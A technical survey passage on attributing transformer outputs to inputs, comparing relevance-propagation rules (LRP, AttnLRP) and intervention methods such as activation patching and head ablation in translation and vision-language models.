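*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) compares the contributions of sound and lip movements in audio-visual speech recognition, where encoder-decoder models with cross-attention still dominate. It uses Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the output over many combinations of the other features. Each value is for a particular output token and reflects everything the model does between the feature and that token, so it avoids both omissions of ALTI+. For encoder-decoder models, however, the features are the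 outputs of the audio and video encoders, so the scores don't account for the context mixing inside each encoder. The method also gives no share to the words already transcribed. A low visual share could mean that the model relied on the sound, but it couldn't show that the model guessed the word from the preceding text.

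## Relevance propagation through both kinds of attention

ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the choice of the next word. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is one part of Transformer Attribution, covers both when used on its own, because it works backward through every operation from the chosen output to the input tokens.

LRP has rules for individual operations, such as linear maps, products, the softmax and normalization. Self-attention and cross-attention consist of the same operations, so LRP can go through both without a special case. But researchers disagree about the rules for the softmax and for products. In self-attention, the choice of rules only affects how LRP divides relevance among the tokens of one stream, while in cross-attention it also affects how much relevance each stream gets.

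### Keeping the total constant

LRP's basic principle is conservation, which means that the relevance at every layer adds up to the output score f:

f = Σᵢ Rᵢ (last layer) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ (input)

In a linear map, let zᵢⱼ be what input i adds to output j. The simplest rule gives each input its proportional part:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

In the earlier example, three inputs add 3, 1 and −2 to an output with a relevance of 1. This rule gives them 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Transformer Attribution's version counts only positive contributions and gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Another version splits the relevance equally between the positive and negative contributions and gives them 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the input that lowered the output gets the most relevance. All three results add up to 1, so they all satisfy conservation, which rules out some attributions but allows many others.

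A residual connection adds the attention block's output to the token's earlier content, so relevance splits between the two. A function that acts on one number at a time, like the nonlinearity in a feed-forward block, passes its relevance on unchanged.

Every decoder layer in an encoder-decoder model uses the encoder's output, so relevance can't be propagated through a simple chain of layers. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) first propagate relevance down through the decoder, where each cross-attention block passes some of it to the encoder. They then propagate all the relevance that reached the encoder through its layers to the source words. The total relevance within the decoder shrinks from layer to layer, but the relevance of the source and the prefix together still adds up to the output score.

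Small differences in the share of relevance that each decoder layer passes to the encoder add up across layers. If each of six decoder layers passes 15% of its relevance to the encoder, the source ends up with 62% of the total. At 12% per layer, it ends up with 54%.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) started from gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. They showed that this method is a form of LRP and that it breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer.

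Relevance propagation introduces errors in layer normalization and in attention heads. Propagating relevance through layer normalization multiplies it by ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the relevance remains. In an attention head, the error depends on how strongly the attention scores correlate with the vectors they weight. Some correlation is likely, since the model computes the scores from those same vectors.

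Their remedy is to treat certain quantities as constants while computing the explanation. In normalization, this is the standard deviation, which ALTI also holds fixed. In attention, it is the attention weights. The head then becomes a linear map from values to outputs, and the proportional rule applies to each component of the vectors:

R(vⱼ) = Σᵢ (Aᵢⱼvⱼ / Σₖ Aᵢₖvₖ) R(oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the head's output for query token i. In practice, a programmer blocks the gradient at the attention weights and the standard deviation, then runs ordinary gradient × input.

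Ali and colleagues write the attention head with two separate input sequences, so their rule covers cross-attention without modification. They also note that, under this rule, the sequence supplying the queries is no longer connected to the head's output and so receives zero relevance through the head. It can still receive relevance through the residual connection.

The rules were tested by replacing every word of a text with a placeholder, restoring the words from most to least relevant, and recording the probability of the correct class along the way. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and one set of tweets labelled by emotion. A larger area is better.

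| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.675 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| With the attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| With the normalization rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| With both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalization rule. The attention rule alone made the result slightly worse on IMDB, and adding it to the normalization rule gained between 0.001 and 0.015. Yet the attention rule determines how much credit each stream gets in a mixed model. The test could not check this division of credit because it used text classifiers, in which queries and values come from the same sentence.

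### Propagating through the softmax

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that treating attention weights as fixed gives the queries and keys no relevance, which they say makes the explanation less faithful. Their method treats normalization the same way but also propagates relevance through the attention weights.

An attention output is a sum of products Aᵢⱼvⱼ. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size and then splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors. The weight therefore receives

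R(Aᵢⱼ) = Σₚ Aᵢⱼvⱼₚ R(oᵢₚ) / (2oᵢₚ)

where p runs over the components of the vectors, and the values receive the other half. Without the 2, both factors would get the full amount and the total would double. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in two ways, one of them from Shapley values. If either factor of a product is zero, the product is zero, so neither factor can claim more of the result than the other.

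For the softmax, let sⱼ be the score that produces the weight Aⱼ in one row of the attention map. The rule is

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ × (R(Aⱼ) − Aⱼ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

The relevance rule for the softmax comes from approximating the softmax by a linear function around the actual scores. This function has a constant term, which takes up part of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because the softmax of N zero scores gives each token a weight of 1/N, so some of every weight exists without any contribution from the scores. Relevance is still conserved if the constant is counted as an additional input, as they do, but the relevance that reaches the tokens no longer adds up to the output score.

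### One cross-attention step under both rules

In an earlier example, the word "bus" attended to a red bus, with weight 0.9 and value (1, 0), and to a green tree, with weight 0.1 and value (0, 1). Scores of 2.2 and 0 produce those weights. Suppose the model answers "red", and only the first component of the output matters for this answer and has a relevance of 1.

With fixed weights, the bus region contributes 0.9 × 1 and the tree 0.1 × 0, so the bus region receives all the relevance.

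AttnLRP gives 0.5 to the bus region's value and 0.5 to the attention weight. The softmax rule passes 2.2 × (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.11 from the weight to the score, and the remaining 0.39 goes to the constant. The score is a product of the word's query and the region's key, so each receives 0.055.

| Rule | Image (values and keys) | Text (query) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
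| AttnLRP | 0.555 | 0.055 | 0.39 |

Little relevance returns to the text through the query here, but the constant can have a large effect once the residual connection is included. Suppose the residual connection receives 0.4 of a block's relevance and the attention branch 0.6. With fixed weights, the image gets 60% and the text 40%. Under AttnLRP, the image gets 0.6 × 0.555 = 0.333, the text gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.055 = 0.433, and the constant takes the rest. The image then has 43% of the relevance that reaches the two streams. The model, input and output are the same in both cases, so a statement such as "60% of this answer came from the image" means little unless the reader knows which propagation rule was used.

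There are good reasons for either choice. Holding the attention weights fixed, as ALTI+ does, traces the content that arrived through the values, while AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the query for directing attention. When both regions have the same value, the weights make no difference, and AttnLRP sensibly gives the query a relevance of 0.

The results are harder to interpret when a token with a large weight contributes nothing to the output, as the end-of-sentence marker often does in translation. Suppose the marker has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, and a source word with a weight of 0.1 supplies the entire output. Using the same scores of 2.2 and 0, AttnLRP gives the query −0.495, the marker's key −0.495 and the source word's value 0.5. The negative numbers make sense as measures of influence, because more attention to the marker would have shrunk the output. But they can't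 be shares of the output, and they leave the source sentence with a total of almost zero even though all the content came from it.

The division among the source tokens is also partly arbitrary. Subtracting 2.2 from both scores changes neither the weights nor the output. The query still gets −0.495, but the other −0.495 moves from the marker's key to the source word's key.

Spreading the constant's relevance equally over the scores, as Voita and colleagues do, would keep the total on the tokens. In the bus example, the tree's score would then receive 0.195. But that score is 0, so the next step would have to divide 0.195 in proportion to products that add up to 0, which requires dividing by 0. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this method on the language model LLaMA 2, relevances reached about 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4, and the heatmap looked like random noise.

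### Source and prefix in translation

Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure how much a translation model relies on the source and how much on the prefix, a question that ALTI+ later addressed too. They trained the standard six-layer translation transformer on 1 to 30 million English–French sentence pairs. For each output token, they propagated the score of the model's top choice and summed the relevance of the source tokens and the prefix tokens separately. The two sums are scaled to total 1, so the source share is always 1 at the first token, where there is no prefix yet.

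They counted only positive contributions because the version that weights positive and negative contributions equally had not given "reasonable contribution patterns". They based this judgement on how plausible the heatmaps looked, and the example with 3, 1 and −2 shows why that version looked wrong.

They averaged all their results over 1,000 sentence pairs because they wanted to find patterns in the model's behaviour rather than explain single predictions. The source share changes with position in the sentence, so all pairs in a set had the same source length and the same translation length, for instance 20 and 23 tokens. Sets with other lengths showed the same patterns.

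The source share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. During training on a million pairs, the source share first fell, then rose, then slowly fell. After about 20,000 batches, the contributions were close to their final distribution.

In other experiments, Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source share dropped at all positions, even when the false prefix was only one token long. Ferrando and colleagues' hallucination test with ALTI+ later gave a similar result. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement makes the finding more convincing.

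Voita and colleagues then tested a suspected cause, which is that a translation model normally trains on correct prefixes but in use has to continue its own, possibly faulty, ones. They compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, in which the model learns from translations it has generated itself. When given unrelated prefixes, the model trained with minimum risk training had the highest source share of the models compared. Replacing 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones during ordinary training also raised the source share, while doing the same to the source tokens lowered it.

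Voita and colleagues found that the source's end-of-sentence token contributed far more to the translation than other source tokens. This seems to conflict with the work on contribution vectors, since the token's value vector in cross-attention is often close to zero. The two findings may be compatible, because LRP scores the input token, whose content the encoder can spread to other positions before cross-attention. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model uses the token to estimate the distance to the end of the sentence. But LRP can also pass relevance to the token through its key, so the high score may partly reflect the propagation rule.

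Achtibat and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Voita and colleagues apply the rule for linear maps to both factors of a product, which doubles the relevance there. Rescaling the final total to 1 wouldn't correct this, because relevance passes through different numbers of products on its way to the source and to the prefix. Averaging over 1,000 sentences doesn't help either, since the error is systematic. The absolute values of the source shares are therefore doubtful, but comparisons between models of the same design are safer because the same distortion affects both. *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) extended this kind of analysis to models that learn to translate without paired sentences.

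### AttnLRP on an encoder-decoder model

Achtibat and colleagues tested one model with cross-attention, the encoder-decoder language model Flan-T5-XL. They gave it passages and questions from SQuAD v2, where annotators have marked the answer in the passage, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. The first column below shows how often the highest-scoring token was part of the marked answer. The second shows the intersection over union between all positively scored tokens and the marked answer.

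| Method | Top token in the answer | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GAE | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| LRP with fixed weights | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AtMan | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Rollout | 0.02 | 0.08 |

AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. GAE finds the answer as often as AttnLRP but also gives many other tokens positive scores, partly because it discards negative evidence.

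The two LRP methods perform almost equally, so the test gives little reason to prefer either rule. It also measures plausibility. A model has to use the question to find the answer, but a faithful attribution that marked words in the question would have a lower overlap.

The test also can't show which rule divides credit correctly between source and prefix. Flan-T5 usually gives the answer directly, so Achtibat and colleagues explained only the first token of each answer. The decoder has not written anything at that point, so only the passage and question can receive credit. A suitable test would explain later tokens, remove source and prefix words separately, and compare the effects with the shares of credit each rule assigns.

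AttnLRP has a clearer advantage on decoder-only models, which have no separate cross-attention layers. Achtibat and colleagues ran perturbation tests on LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. They measured the area between the curves for removing the least relevant tokens first and the most relevant tokens first, and a larger area is better. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, compared with 1.72 for fixed weights and 1.61 for GAE. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 10.93, 7.85 and 9.79 respectively. On faithfulness, these results favour propagating relevance through the softmax.

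The gap between the two LRP methods was largest on Mixtral 8x7b, where AttnLRP's top token was in the answer 96% of the time and the fixed-weight method's top token was in it 50% of the time. But Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose among feed-forward blocks, so much of the difference may come from outside attention. On an image classifier, the gap almost disappeared (6.19 against 6.06) once both methods used the same rule to reduce noise. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in such models when speed matters.

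### Relevance of positions

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods ignore the information about token order that a transformer also needs. Relevance that should go to a token's position is lost, which violates conservation. The paper treats each input as a token-position pair and introduces separate rules for several ways of encoding positions.

A method that drops the relevance assigned to positions could change the balance between the source and the prefix. Suppose the source receives 0.6 of the relevance, including 0.2 for positions, and the prefix receives 0.4, including 0.05 for positions. Without the position part, the source's share falls from 60% to 53%.

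The effect also depends on how the model encodes positions. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Ali and colleagues checked conservation using these combined vectors, so their totals include positions but don't separate them from the words. Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. If the attention weights are held fixed, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so none can reach these positions. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys, so it can reach the positions too.

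## Interventions on cross-attention and self-attention heads

Most attribution methods estimate contributions from an unaltered run of the model. An intervention changes a value inside the model and measures how the output changes. The perturbation test applies the same idea to input tokens, so it can show that an image region matters, but not which attention head carried information from that region to the answer.

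### Activation patching and head ablation

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model correctly answers "puppy" when asked whether a photograph shows a puppy or a goat. This is the clean run. The corrupted run asks the same question about a photograph of a goat. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, but replaces one value, such as one head's output at one token, with its value from the clean run. If Δ is the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat", the head's effect is

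effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the head has an effect of 3, which is half of the total difference of 6.

Head ablation removes a head's output from the clean run, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. The results can disagree with those from restoring a head's clean output in a corrupted run. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one may bring back the right answer, while ablating only one may change almost nothing.

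### What to change in a cross-attention layer

In an earlier example, the word "bus" put weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on a red bus with the value (1, 0) and a green tree with the value (0, 1), so the head's output was (0.9, 0.1). A researcher can intervene on this head in three places:

- Replacing the whole output tests everything the head adds to the word, but doesn't separate where the head looked from what it found there.
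- Replacing the keys and values with those from another image tests what the other stream supplies. If the new image has a green bus and the researcher swaps only the values, the weights stay the same and the output becomes (0, 1).
- Replacing the weights while keeping the values tests the choice of region, as when the earlier question changed from the bus to the tree. Swapping the queries has the same kind of effect.

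*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) makes the last two changes separately, in vision-language models that have to read a letter from one panel of an image. When the researchers replaced the queries of 32 heads with those from a run that pointed to another panel, the model gave that panel's letter in 74.0% of cases. It never did so when they used 32 random heads from the same layers. When they instead gave the heads the values from another image, the model gave the letter at the original panel's position in the new image in 93.7% of cases. Both the query route and the value route therefore affect the answer, but the experiment can't determine how an attribution should divide credit between them.

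### The same change in a joined sequence

Removing a cross-attention layer, or setting its gate to zero in a gated design, cuts off the other stream at that depth. The word tokens keep the image content they already have and can still exchange it in the self-attention layers. In a joined-sequence model, removing a self-attention layer cuts the links between words and image tokens as well as those within each group, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing any of them.

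Attention among image tokens may have a function of its own. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) blocks this attention to test whether it helps correct the model's representation of which object is where. Cross-attention layers have no attention among image tokens, so this intervention doesn't apply to them.

Researchers often isolate the links from image to text with attention knockout, which sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. In a joined sequence, blocking the image removes image content but also amplifies text content, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the text tokens. In the earlier example with 256 image tokens and 10 text tokens, the image had 56% of the attention weight, so blocking it more than doubles each text token's weight. In a separate cross-attention layer, blocking every image token would leave the softmax with nothing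 to normalize, so researchers have to set the layer's output to zero instead.

Some interventions work in only one of the designs. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, added a constant to the scores of all image tokens in the later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without any training, this recovered part of the improvement in visual question answering that reinforcement learning had produced. In the example with 266 tokens, adding 0.69 to every image score would raise the image's share of attention from 56% to 72%. In a cross-attention layer whose keys all come from the image, the same change would have no effect because it would shift every score in a row equally.

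### BLIP and LLaVA compared

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of the two designs. They patched the cross-attention heads of BLIP and the self-attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which joins image and text into one sequence.

Earlier patching studies corrupted images by adding random noise to their vectors, which can put the model into states it never normally reaches. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead used semantic image pairs, which are real photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as the animal lying on grass (a puppy or a goat), an object's state (a modern or an ancient building), or a facial expression. The backgrounds could also vary. To corrupt the text, they replaced both answer options in the question with wrong options of the same token length.

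Patching showed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered when the corruption used image pairs, but that only the last blocks mattered when it used noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the image-pair result more, partly because it agrees with research on text models. This agreement is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't independently confirm the result.

They then looked for heads with an effect at least two standard deviations above average on all three datasets. BLIP had three:

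| BLIP head | Large effect when the researchers corrupted | Function suggested by its attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image or text | Object detection: attends to the patches that match the word |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image only | Object suppression: attends away from the object |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text only | Outlier suppression: reduces attention to uninformative patches that otherwise receive very high weights |

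A head's function can depend on the input. On faces, the detection head linked the word for an emotion to the mouth, and the object-suppression head suppressed outliers rather than objects. The main text lists seven LLaVA heads that had large effects under both kinds of corruption, and all seven suppressed outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads ground words in the image, while LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

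The patching results are better supported than this conclusion. The researchers patched BLIP at the word for the correct answer, but LLaVA at the marker that opens the model's reply. This choice was reasonable because patching LLaVA at the answer word changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, compared with up to 0.4 at the marker. But the marker names no object, so an attention map that starts from it can hardly show a head linking a word to its object. The researchers also examined the maps only of LLaVA's heads that mattered for both image and text. They left out 12 heads that mattered only for the image, although BLIP's object-suppression head is of that kind. Patching shows that a head affects the answer, but the head's suggested function comes from reading its attention map.

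Later work suggests that self-attention heads may be able to ground content in an image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) studied how Qwen3-VL-8B, which also joins its inputs, matches options in a second image to a reference in the first. In a group of 32 heads, 53% of the attention from the correct option's tokens to the first image went to the matching region, compared with 6% for a wrong option. These heads link one image to another rather than a word to an image, but they find specific objects. LLaVA's result may therefore reflect the model, the task or the token chosen for patching as much as the type of attention.

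### From image to answer in joined sequences

Much of the other intervention research examines how image content reaches the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention between groups of tokens in four LLaVA models, using about 920 examples of each of six kinds of question. They found that the lower layers pass general information about the image to the question tokens, the middle layers pass them information about the objects the question is about, and the higher layers pass the combined information to the last token. *What's in the Image?* (2024) likewise found that the prompt's text tokens are essential. The model failed completely when the image was hidden from them, but its output still achieved an F1 score of 0.4 when the image was hidden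 from the tokens it generated.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that image information took a different route in ten joined-sequence models asked to name the main object in a photograph. It went to the tokens that mark the start of the reply, including the last one, and very little went to the question tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping only the links from the image to these start-of-reply tokens preserved 97.7% of the answer's logit.

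The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Unlike many questions in the earlier LLaVA study, Kim and colleagues' question doesn't name an object, so its tokens have no particular object to attend to in the image. In this test, Kim and colleagues also kept only the heads needed to preserve 80% of the original logit, which could have excluded heads that pass image content to the question.

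In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that information about an object travels directly from its image tokens to the last token in LLaVA-1.5, but also by other routes. They blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last token. The model kept 82% of its original performance when they did this in layers 15 to 24, and 67% when they did it in every layer. On most questions, enough information therefore still reached the last token through the text or from image tokens outside the blocked area.

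Kim and colleagues also showed that testing heads one at a time can miss how they work together. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They therefore ablated many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model:

predicted logit = b + Σₕ θₕxₕ

Here xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and θₕ is its estimated contribution. On average, the equation explained more than 77% of the variation in the logit for all ten models. The heads' contributions did not correlate significantly with their attention to the image. For individual image tokens, however, contribution and attention correlated at 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

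### Shared heads for text and images

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) tests whether the same heads retrieve evidence from text and from images. It uses Qwen3-VL-30B, a joined-sequence model with 1,536 attention heads, and long documents that contain both kinds of evidence. The researchers replaced the passage or image that supports an answer with material of the same size from another document. They scored each head by how much its attention to that position fell, and lowered the scores of heads that spread their attention evenly.

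They measured the overlap between the best text heads and the best image heads as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. It was 0.143 for the top 4, which means the lists share one head, and 0.379 for the top 20, which means they share 11. The paper describes the top-20 overlap as only about a third, but more than half of each list is the same. The order within the lists hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.042 for the top 20. The best image heads were almost all in layers 22 to 36, while the text heads were spread across early and late layers.

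The score that the paper calls causal measures a change in a head's attention, so it shows that the head responds to the evidence. Because it doesn't measure a change in the answer, the researchers would also have to ablate or patch the head to show that the answer depends on it. The selected heads are still useful, since their attention identified the supporting image with an F1 score of 0.776, compared with 0.617 when the same model had to name its sources.

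Asking whether the two streams share heads makes sense only when a head can attend to both. In Llama 3.2, the heads are separate by design: a cross-attention head takes its values from the image alone, and a self-attention head can get image content only from text tokens that already hold it. T5Gemma 2 would allow a comparable test because its merged attention puts both streams under one softmax.

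### Repeating the tests on cross-attention models

The findings about question tokens, reply markers and shared retrieval heads all come from joined-sequence models, and none of these studies repeats its test on a model with separate cross-attention layers. In Llama 3.2, one could set the cross-attention output to zero for the question tokens, then for the last token, and compare the effects. Readers also have to check what a paper means by "cross-attention". For example, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) write about cross-attention in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, but all three of their models use self-attention over a joined sequence.

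The closest to a repeat is *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026). They asked models about objects that weren't in the image, and patched whole attention and feed-forward blocks rather than single heads. They tested four joined-sequence models and Llama 3.2, which has 8 cross-attention layers among its 40. Some blocks had a larger effect when the model correctly answered "no", and others when it wrongly answered "yes". In Llama 3.2, a cross-attention layer showed the strongest difference in favour of correct answers, at 0.91 standard deviations. The image enters this model only through cross-attention, so at least one of those layers was likely to matter, and Liu and colleagues treat the result as a check on their method.

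Halving the output of the blocks associated with wrong answers reduced those answers by 76% in Llama 3.2 and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Across all five models, these blocks tended to be in the early layers or at either end of the network, while the blocks associated with correct answers tended to be in the middle and later layers. But the evidence that the models share a layout comes partly from a statistical test that found no significant differences, which is weaker than evidence of similarity. The study also corrupts images with random noise, the method that Golovanevsky and colleagues consider unreliable.

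*Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2's cross-attention weights favour the same image positions whatever the text token. If so, swapping queries might have much less effect than in the experiment with lettered panels, and patching could test this. But the study added up the weights of all heads, which could hide individual heads that do respond to the question.

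### Unfamiliar states and compensating heads

Like deleting parts of the input, an intervention can lower accuracy just by putting the model in an unfamiliar state. *Seen but Unsaid* tested for this by checking whether the length of the model's internal vectors stayed within its normal range (1st to 99th percentile). Blocking the links between two images pushed Qwen3-VL-8B outside that range on 53% of items, but InternVL3.5-8B on only 1.9%. In another set of 500 items, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points on those that stayed within the range. The researchers therefore also tested interventions that preserve the total attention weight. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the image's keys and values with averages instead of zeros.

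Other heads can also compensate for a missing one. In the experiment with lettered panels, the model gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases when, apart from one token in the prompt, only the 32 selected heads could attend to the image, compared with 4.8% when random heads took their place. Yet when the researchers blocked only the selected heads from the image, the model was still right in 88.2% of cases. The selected heads are sufficient for the task but rarely necessary, so an ablation test alone would have made them look unimportant.

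Liu and colleagues found that restoring a whole group of blocks together had, on average, only 32% of the sum of the blocks' separate effects. They interpret this as redundancy, but a chain of blocks would give a similar result. If one block passes its information to a second, restoring either one may recover the same answer, so adding their effects counts that recovery twice. Neither block would be redundant in that case, because removing either one would break the chain.

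Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when parts of them are removed. Mann and colleagues removed individual components of the hidden vectors, chosen because they predicted whether an answer was correct. Removing five lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in identifying objects by 8.3 points, while removing about half the components in a layer lowered the accuracy of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL by no more than one point. The layer-by-layer effects that Liu and colleagues measured also correlated at no more than 0.33 between models, and the effects in two sizes of InternVL3 were no more alike than those in unrelated models.
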